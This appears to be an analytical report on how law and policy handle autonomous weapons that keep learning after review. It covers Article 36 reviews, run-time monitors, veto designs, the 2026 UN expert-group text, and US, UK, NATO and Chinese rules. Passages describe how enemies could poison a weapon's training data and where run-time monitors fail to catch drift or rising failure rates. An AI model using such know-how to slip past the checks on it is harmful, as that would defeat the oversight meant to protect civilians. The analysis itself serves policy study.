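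The solution is much more workable for learning that people can explain, because a neural network has no equivalent of the distance to the nearest limit. In the earlier example of a model with a million weights, moving each weight by a millionth was enough to make the model classify a truck as a tank. Capping how far the weights can move therefore does little to limit what the weapon can do. Reviewers might have to make the interval so short that the weapon learned almost nothing between reviews, and then the army might as well retrain it between missions.

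### Optimising and changing behaviour

Reviewing a weapon again after every small improvement would be wasteful, so McFarland and Assaad distinguish optimising from changing behaviour. A weapon optimises if it gets better at pursuing a fixed goal without increasing the risk of unlawful behaviour, and this doesn't strictly require another review. Another review is required if learning creates a new type of risk to civilians or increases an existing one. For example, a weapon shouldn't learn to attack targets closer to civilians than its first reviewers assumed, even if it would destroy more targets that way.

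The condition about risk is justified because a fixed goal guarantees very little. A drone meant to destroy radars could start attacking everything that transmits and still be pursuing that goal.

A borderline case is harder. Suppose a drone attacks military trucks on the road. In 1,000 attacks it misses 200 times, and one miss in 20 kills a civilian, so ten civilians die. The drone then learns to wait until the truck stops, which reduces its misses to 50 in 1,000 attacks and the deaths from those misses to 2.5 on average. But trucks often stop at filling stations, where six bystanders die in attacks that hit the right truck. Total civilian deaths have fallen from 10 to 8.5.

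Under McFarland and Assaad's distinction, this change would need a review, because most of the people who die now are bystanders at filling stations instead of people on the road, which is probably a new type of risk. In other respects the change looks like optimising, since the goal and the targets are the same, the drone is more accurate, and fewer civilians die. A review still seems right, because a reviewer might allow the drone to wait for trucks to stop but forbid attacks near filling stations, and more of those 8.5 people would live.

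Nobody could have known that this case was borderline without first estimating who was dying and where, which is a large part of what a review would do. The drone's software would record only that it was hitting more trucks. A cruder rule for triggering reviews might work better in practice. The state could require a review whenever learning changes what the weapon attacks, where or when, and let the weapon adjust its aim freely within limits that reviewers have already approved. This rule would send some harmless changes to review, but engineers could apply it by comparing the weapon's behaviour before and after learning, without estimating casualties.

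### Learning to spare and learning to attack

Boothby thinks it would be legally and ethically acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians and other protected people or objects more reliably, but unacceptable for it to learn to loosen limits that people had set to reflect targeting law. For cases in between, he wants testers to establish how the learning is limited and whether all its possible results would comply with the law.

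Some changes are clearly unacceptable, but even a change that seems acceptable can make a weapon less safe, because its model can get better at recognising one protected thing and worse at another. Suppose a drone encounters 100 ambulances and 1,000 farm vehicles in a year. At first it recognises 90% of the ambulances and 98% of the farm vehicles, so it misidentifies 10 ambulances and 20 farm vehicles, or 30 in total. After learning, it recognises 99% of the ambulances but only 95% of the farm vehicles, so it misidentifies 1 ambulance and 50 farm vehicles, or 51 in total. Its makers could truthfully say that it had become better at recognising ambulances, even though it made more errors overall.

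Engineers could avoid this by keeping the reviewed model and giving the learned one only a veto:

**attack only if the reviewed model and the learned model both approve**

The learned model can't allow an attack that the reviewed model would have blocked, whatever it learns. Its learning can only remove options, like the updates in Arkin's ethical adaptor. An enemy who poisoned the training data could stop the drone from firing but couldn't add a bus to its targets.

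This protection has drawbacks. The enemy might teach the drone to spare tanks by painting red crosses on them, and a gun that learned to hold fire against real missiles would endanger its own ship. The number of mistakes could even rise a little if a drone spares a real tank, flies on and attacks a tractor that the reviewed model always misclassified as a tank, but the reviewers would have had a chance to find that error.

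### Limits that operate during use

Another way to keep learning within bounds is to check the weapon's actions as it operates. A run-time monitor, which is separate software and usually much simpler than the part that learns, compares the system's actions with rules that people set in advance. If the drone is about to leave its area or exceed its permitted number of attacks, the monitor can block the action or switch to a safe alternative, such as flying home. A 2018 US defence report recommended building this kind of constraint into the most demanding adaptive systems from early in their development. Ellis and colleagues cite work on monitors for cruise control in a driving simulator and for an aircraft in a flight simulator, but neither setting closely resembles combat.

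A monitor lets reviewers approve the limits on a weapon's behavior and worry less about what it does within them. If the monitor prevents a drone from attacking more than four times, the drone can't learn to attack a fifth time. Some lawyers also want the weapon to stop and request instructions from its operator when it isn't working as intended, and to have protection against tampering.

But a monitor can enforce only what it can measure. It can count attacks or read a clock with near certainty. To enforce a rule against attacking civilians, it would have to recognise them, and if it used a neural network to do so, the reviewers would have the same problem with that network. A drone can stay within its limits on area, time and number of attacks and still hit four buses.

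The monitor also has to act in time. If a drone dives at 50 metres per second and needs two seconds to detect a problem and pull out, detection must begin at least 100 metres from the target. If the camera can't distinguish a bus from a truck until the drone is 80 metres away, the drone will hit the bus even if the monitor correctly identifies it. Some weapons have no safe alternative, since a gun that stops firing may leave its ship undefended.

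Failure rates are especially hard to monitor. If learning raised a drone's failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, each attack would look normal until the drone made a mistake, which would take 100 attacks on average. Even then, one mistake would be weak evidence that the rate had changed. A monitor can stop a forbidden action that it recognises, but several civilians may die before it becomes clear that the weapon is failing more often.

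### A proposal to withdraw approval

In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose a registration system for AI agents, including military ones, that would tie a weapon's legal authority to the version that passed legal review. A defence force would register each autonomous system together with the state of its model, and link the legal review to that entry. Periodic checks would compare the system in use with the registered one. If a check found that the system had learned something without authorisation, the system would lose some or all of its authority to act. In their view, the duty to review should then apply again, because the system in use is no longer the one the reviewers saw.

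No state has adopted this. Blycha and colleagues have not yet run their planned simulations, and they leave the details for lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

The idea fits retraining between missions quite well. If somebody loads a new model onto a drone without permission, the next check will reveal it and the drone will stay on the ground. For weapons that learn in service, the result depends largely on which changes count as "unauthorised". If no learning is authorised in advance, the gun would lose its authorisation at the first check after it corrected *k*. If some learning is authorised, somebody has to decide beforehand which changes are acceptable, which is the forward-looking review that McFarland and Assaad describe.

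The weapon could also learn something and act on it before the next check. Blycha and colleagues would put the limits on a chip inside the weapon, so that the weapon's authority expires at a fixed time or place even if it has lost contact. That would limit how long a bad update could do harm, but an order to withdraw authority would not reach the weapon until the link returned.

They apply a one-way rule, similar to the veto, to a learning component in their own system. The component can narrow what an AI agent may do, but only people can widen it. They would also limit how much the component can narrow, because a wrongful refusal might breach a contract. The equivalent for a weapon would be a limit on how far it can learn to hold fire when it is supposed to be defending somebody.

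### Whether fielding such a weapon is lawful

Lundgren and Wood think fielding a weapon that learns in service would probably be unlawful, because the weapon almost certainly couldn't go through the required testing. They also argue that nobody could ensure that its use would not be unlawful "in some or all circumstances".

That second demand goes beyond Article 36, which requires the state only to determine whether the weapon's use would be unlawful. The answer can be "yes, in some circumstances", as it is for a rifle. A better version of the argument is that reviewers can't make that determination if they can't predict what the weapon will do, so a state that fields it anyway has failed in its duty. This version works only for weapons whose learning is unpredictable.

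They also rely on Article 51 of the protocol, which forbids attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A drone that retrains its target recognition over a city may well fall under this ban. The gun also learns in service, but it doesn't seem to fall under the ban if it fires only over a closed stretch of sea and its software can't move *k* outside a range that reviewers have checked. Its crew can then direct it and limit its effects.

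McFarland and Assaad accept weapons like the gun under certain conditions. They consider repeated review after fielding "legally permissible only within limits", which depend on how much legal risk the weapon's ability to learn creates. Lundgren and Wood cite McFarland and Assaad's article among works on the testing problem, but reach a stricter conclusion.

This conditional view is more convincing as a statement of the law, because Article 36 doesn't mention learning and some learning is easy to predict. In practice, the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Engineers want weapons to learn in service mainly so that they can cope with unforeseen situations, which reviewers can't assess in advance. The more a weapon could gain from learning, the harder McFarland and Assaad's condition will usually be to meet. The gun meets it because it has so little to learn. If most of the weapons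 that armed forces want are more like the drone over the city, Lundgren and Wood could be right about nearly every case even if their general principle is wrong.

Under Article 36, the state that wants the weapon also decides whether the reviewers are "sufficiently certain". It doesn't have to show its reasoning to anyone, and in the middle of a war it may be easily convinced. That is a fairly good argument for a simpler rule, even one that would forbid a few acceptable guns.

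## Government and international rules that turn on learning

A state that reviews its own weapons decides how much learning to allow. Other states can influence that decision only by agreeing on common rules, and no treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The closest to one is a text that diplomats have been drafting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At least one draft had a clause on weapons that learn during use. China, NATO, Britain and the United States have their own policies on learning or explanation.

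### What the UN text covers

All 128 parties to the convention can take part in its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a sentence. Between 2024 and 2026 it drafted "elements of an instrument", which are provisions that might go into a treaty or something weaker.

The GGE on LAWS doesn't mention learning in its description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its *Rolling text* (2025), in the draft dated 18 December, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. By September 2026 the key words were "is capable of". On 4 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record the group's understanding that the description depends on what a system can do, not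 on what it was designed for, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

The chair's reading could cover more weapons than the American definition appears to. Under it, Anduril's Altius drone may count as autonomous even though an operator approves each target, because the drone can carry out a whole attack by itself. The reading also leaves unclear whether a weapon that learns is already "capable" of something it might learn to do later.

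The chair also explained that officers have chosen a "specific group of targets" if they have picked out a particular enemy formation. If they have named only a class of targets and the weapon decides which members to attack, the weapon falls within the description. The American rule treats general types of target, such as a model of tank, in much the same way.

### The clause on machine learning

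The December draft mentions learning once, in a list of measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control over these weapons. That measure is to ensure that changes made by the system, "including through real-time machine learning", do not "significantly" alter a weapon's mission parameters without "human intervention". The draft doesn't define mission parameters, but the preceding measure deals with the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so the term presumably refers to limits of that kind.

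The wording changed during 2026. On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged the group to keep several parts of the latest version, including an assurance that "only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters" (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). That sounds stricter than the December wording, but the quoted words are her paraphrase.

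Two days later the chair circulated a revision. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates that the draft now used "material" throughout, because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. He seems to have been describing the same clause, so it probably still had a qualifier, with "material" in place of "significantly".

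The group adopted its report the following night. The official date is 4 September because the chair stopped the clock, but the meeting ended early on the 5th. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. A clause on mission parameters appears to have stayed in the report as paragraph 36D. Türkiye's delegate was still discussing a paragraph 36D a few hours before the adoption, and it is not among the losses that Human Rights Watch listed afterwards.

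Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that 36D still lets a weapon act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has "previously authorized". It gave self-protection and navigation as examples. It also said the report should not require states to share source code or training data. Without access to these, other governments would find it very hard to check whether a weapon can change its own parameters.

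### Learning to aim and learning to attack something new

The imagined anti-aircraft gun that corrects its own aim would meet the December wording with little difficulty, because it fires at the same kinds of target, in the same area and for the same half-hour as before. A large enough correction could drop shells outside the area even if the software never changed the area setting, but the gun's makers can prevent this by limiting the size of the correction.

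The loitering weapon that learns to attack lone fuel trucks is harder. Suppose its commander has permitted it to attack only missile launchers in a certain valley. Most people would expect the clause to rule this out, but whether it does depends on what counts as a parameter:

**objects attacked = objects inside the area that the software labels as a permitted type**

The weapon could start attacking fuel trucks in two ways. It could add "fuel truck" to the list of permitted types, which would plainly modify a mission parameter. Or it could start labelling fuel trucks as launchers. The list would still read "missile launchers", so a government could plausibly say that the system had not modified any mission parameter. Neural networks learn in the second way, because training changes how they label things, not what the commander typed in before launch.

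It would be better to read "types of targets" as the things the weapon will actually attack, because the clause would then cover both cases. But somebody would have to find out what the weapon attacks after it has learned something. For a neural network, this means comparing the old and new versions on many pictures, which nobody can do for a drone that is already in flight.

Another provision of the December draft might help. It says states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. This describes the fuel-truck case much better than "mission parameters" does. However, the draft doesn't make clear whether a change a weapon makes to itself counts as a modification, and a review afterwards would be too late to protect the truck driver.

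### What "significantly" and "human intervention" leave open

"Significantly" has two obvious problems. The first is that small changes add up. Suppose a drone may search 400 square kilometres, and after each mission it widens the area by 1% because it keeps finding targets near the edge. Nobody would call a 1% change significant. After 70 missions the area is:

**400 × 1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 803 square kilometres**

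If people compare each version of the drone only with the previous one, they will find no significant change, even though the drone's area has doubled. They will catch the drift much earlier if they compare each version with the area a person last approved.

The other problem is how to measure the size of a change. An update that affects only one in 200 of the vehicles a drone encounters could still matter a great deal if those vehicles are all ambulances.

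"Material" is a somewhat better term. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026) records that in the debate on 2 September, the British delegate preferred it for the provision on modified weapons because legal reviewers know the term. In ordinary legal usage, a change is material if it could alter somebody's decision. By that test, the ambulances and the doubled area are both material. But a reviewer can apply the test only if she knows what changed. If the learning is opaque, she may have to retest the weapon to find out whether it has changed enough to require a retest.

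The term "human intervention" is even vaguer. One officer might study each proposed change and approve it after seeing test results. Another might supervise twenty drones that each propose three changes an hour, which gives her one minute to decide on each change. Both are human intervention, though the experiments on AI advice suggest that the second officer would approve many bad changes. An engineer who switched the learning on before launch might also claim to have intervened.

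Türkiye's reading also allows a weapon to act without further approval within parameters that a person has authorised in advance. Some freedom of this kind is reasonable, since otherwise a drone couldn't change course to avoid a missile. But a commander could authorise attacks on "any military vehicle within 100 kilometres", and then hardly anything the weapon learned about vehicles would fall outside the parameters. The clause restricts who may change the limits, not how broad they are. Only the other provisions, on anticipating a weapon's effects and restricting its operations, press commanders to set narrow ones.

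It is also odd to treat navigation as harmless, because a drone that has learned to misjudge its position can hit a neutral country's radar even if its target list has not changed.

Finally, the clause concerns changes made "by the system". An army could run a program at headquarters that retrains its drones every night and sends out the new versions without anybody looking at them. The clause could still cover this, because the word "including" makes real-time learning only an example. But a government could argue that the program isn't part of the weapon, or that the people who set it up had already intervened. Retraining between missions is safer than learning in flight only if somebody checks the result before the next mission.

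### What the group decided about explanation

The December draft said states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", though it did not use the word "explainable". It said states should train people to understand what the weapon's autonomous functions can and can't do. It also said states should use testing and training to make sure people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects.

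An interface can be easy to understand without revealing anything about what the system has learned. For example, an operator can read "TRUCK, 94%" on a screen without knowing that last night's update made the drone label snow-covered ambulances as trucks.

The July 2026 draft went further, with a paragraph that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how these weapons operate and function, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). This was the closest the group came to requiring explainable learning. But a state could have argued that it met the requirement if its engineers could explain individual decisions, without explaining what the weapon had learned since its last test.

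On 2 September, delegates argued about the paragraph. Spain called predictable, explainable and traceable systems "cornerstones" for complying with the law. Australia accepted the idea but wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", arguing that what matters is whether people know enough to exercise their judgement. Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common sense, since any responsible user would want both, but didn't make the same case for explainability.

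The British delegate made the most precise proposal. She wanted the sentence to require that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using it. Most rules don't specify who needs the explanation. She took "traceable" to mean that people can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output, and suggested dropping the word because she considered it so close to "explainable". This similarity seems overstated, since a drone with a perfect log can still do things that nobody can explain.

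A speaker for Utrecht University thought the four words mattered less than their content. She said the group could spread that content through the rest of the text, where much of it already appeared. For example, a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate is in effect a rule about predictability. She found traceability the least represented, and proposed that states keep operational logs good enough for reviewing what a weapon did.

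The group eventually removed all four words. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but doesn't specify who objected to these words. The chair had said that some delegations didn't regard the terms as agreed parts of humanitarian law. The American delegate had said that the text should state legal principles accurately and make clear when something wasn't a legal principle. That is a fair point about drafting, but the group could have kept explainability as a recommendation.

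A weaker requirement remained, that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The chair described it when he presented the report to a preparatory meeting for November's conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He had explained earlier that actual understanding is difficult to ensure.

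This requirement is close to Wood's position on explainability. A commander can understand a frozen weapon's anticipated effects from its test record, for instance that it hits a civilian vehicle about once in 1,000 missions, even if nobody can explain its network. The requirement is harder to meet for a weapon that keeps learning, because its test record goes out of date. Neither the chair's description nor the December or July draft requires states to be able to explain what a weapon has learned.

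### China's "evolution" and the Red Cross's ban on unpredictability

In a 2018 paper to the expert group, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: lethality, full autonomy throughout the task, no way for people to stop the weapon once it starts, indiscriminate effects, and "evolution", which means that the weapon learns by itself from its environment and expands its functions in ways "exceeding human expectations". In 2022 China used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, as opposed to acceptable ones that stay under human control.

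The evolution criterion combines learning with predictability. The gun that corrects its aim wouldn't meet it, because its functions don't expand. A drone that learns new enemy radars might not meet it either, if its makers expected that. The weapon that starts attacking fuel trucks meets it fairly clearly. So the criterion identifies roughly the right kind of learning, and does so better than "mission parameters" because it is based on what the weapon can do rather than on its settings.

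The evolution criterion would hardly ever make a difference if a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, which seems the most natural reading. A learning weapon with an off switch would be acceptable however wildly it evolved, and a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately would be unlawful anyway. China could support such a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want. If any one of the five characteristics were enough, the ban would cover every lethal weapon, which can't be the intention.

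The Red Cross has said since 2021 that states should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons after the November conference, Anews reported. In its August paper, it argued that the draft ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, together with the paragraph on explainability, would put existing law on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The group then removed the wording on explainability from that paragraph.

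A ban of this kind doesn't depend on whether a weapon learns, which is mostly an advantage. It could cover a swarm of simple drones whose joint behaviour nobody can foresee without banning the self-correcting gun. But the state that owns the weapon would presumably be the first to decide what "sufficiently" means.

The Red Cross also wants two simpler limits on autonomous weapons. They should not target people, and they should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that could lawfully have been a target while it carried soldiers, but may be back in civilian service when the weapon strikes. These limits would also reduce the risks from learning, because a weapon that attacks only warships has fewer chances to learn a terrible mistake than one that must identify which buses are carrying soldiers. The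 limit on objects would still fail if the weapon learned to label a ferry as a warship.

### NATO and British policy

NATO adopted six principles for responsible military AI in 2021, and one of them is "explainability and traceability". It commits allies to making AI applications "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods and procedures. The principle covers all military AI, from logistics software to weapons, so "appropriately" must mean different things for different systems. A planner can reasonably accept an opaque forecast of how many tyres a brigade will need. The principle doesn't specify how much more an officer should know about a drone's target recognition, or whether she needs a new explanation after each update.

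Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024 to turn its own principles into instructions for its staff. It builds on a 2022 policy that says AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", with the means of understanding them built into the design. The policy is better than the NATO wording in one respect, because engineers have to think about explanation before they build the system. Making a system explainable later is usually harder, and for a neural network it may be impossible.

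But the principle again concerns systems and outputs. An official could comply by ensuring that operators understand what a drone's labels mean and how often the labels are wrong. That might be enough for a frozen weapon, but if the weapon learns, the operators' understanding goes out of date at some point, and they may not know when.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense has the most detailed public procedure for approving autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, most of them need approval from senior officials before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary responsible for research in the first and the one responsible for acquisition in the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders and operators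 can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", and that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator for more input.

The most important exemption from the senior review is for guns and missiles that defend ships, bases and vehicles against sudden attacks while a person supervises them, as long as they don't select people as targets. A ship's gun that kept learning in service could therefore be fielded without the review. This may be defensible, since such guns usually operate where there are few civilians. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, which is when an army will want to field new weapons.

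Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from what the officials approved. Nobody has defined how much difference is substantial, which is also a problem with the UN drafts.

A separate rule requires testers to check again that a system has kept its safety features and still works as intended if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning. The rule makes sense only if it is about lasting changes in how the weapon responds. Taken literally, it would also require a new check whenever a missile goes from searching to diving, which the department can't have meant.

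The rule is clear enough for retraining between missions. Engineers produce a new version, and testers check it before the army uses it. The rule is harder to apply to learning in service. The self-correcting gun changes after every burst, so on a strict reading it would need a new test after every burst, which would leave little reason to keep the learning on. On a looser reading, testers could check the gun across the whole range of corrections its software allows and treat any correction inside that range as already tested. The looser reading is more sensible, but it works only if engineers can say in advance what the learning could produce. A neural network that retrains itself in flight would fail on either reading, so the directive, which doesn't mention opaque in-service learning, comes close to forbidding it.

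The directive also uses "explainable", the word that the UN group removed. It requires weapons to have technologies and data sources that are transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel". This is stronger than the British wording because personnel must be able to explain the technology, not just understand it. But the directive doesn't identify those personnel, and the same passage includes the word "appropriate", so the department can decide how much explanation a given weapon needs.

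The United States requires explainability at home, but the text in Geneva no longer does. A plausible reason for the difference is that the department can waive or rewrite its own directive whenever it likes, while other governments could quote an international text against the United States.

The department may already have rewritten the directive, since the White House's deadline for updating it passed in September. But the department doesn't seem to have published a new edition, and Sari (2026), in a working paper on how these weapons select targets, still cites the edition of 25 January 2023.

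### Four weapons under four rules

The rules would treat the same weapons quite differently. The table is based on the December wording of the UN clause and the assumption that all five of China's characteristics must be present.

| Weapon | UN clause on mission parameters | China's five characteristics | Ban on unpredictable weapons | US retesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun that corrects its aim within checked limits | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Retest after each burst, or one test of the whole range |
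| Loitering weapon that learns in flight to attack fuel trucks | Forbidden only if parameters include how the weapon labels things | Allowed if people can stop it | Forbidden | Needs a retest that nobody can do in time |
| Frozen neural network that recognises tanks | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on how well the tests match the battlefield | No retest until somebody updates it |
| Swarm of twenty drones that follow written rules | Allowed | Allowed | Possibly forbidden | No retest until somebody changes the rules |

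Only the ban on unpredictable weapons covers the last two, which don't learn in service, and it is the vaguest of the four rules. The American rule is the easiest to apply, because testers don't have to decide whether a change was large or surprising before repeating a test, but it binds only the United States.

### The November 2026 conference

States could have turned the September text into law at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and finished early on the 21st. Instead, they agreed to give a group of governmental experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something much weaker.

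Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners had asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year.

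Counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. By September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate, including 70 parties to the convention. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The 70 parties are about 55% of the convention's 128, which would be enough to win an ordinary vote but is not enough when every party has to agree.

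In September, Russia argued that existing law already applies in full and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye also said that the group's work shouldn't become the basis for a binding treaty. China asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Austria had warned that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. Ukraine, which has more recent experience with these drones than almost any other country, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

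Much of the final argument was about the word "negotiate". Some delegations refused to accept it, so the conference settled on "develop", its president told reporters (reported by Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the result a "watered-down mandate".

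The wording on weapons that learn can therefore change again. The expert group sent its September text forward "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so the new group could define mission parameters, drop the clause on changing them, or bring back explainability. A state that fields a learning weapon before 2028 will be subject to the existing law of armed conflict and any policy of its own.
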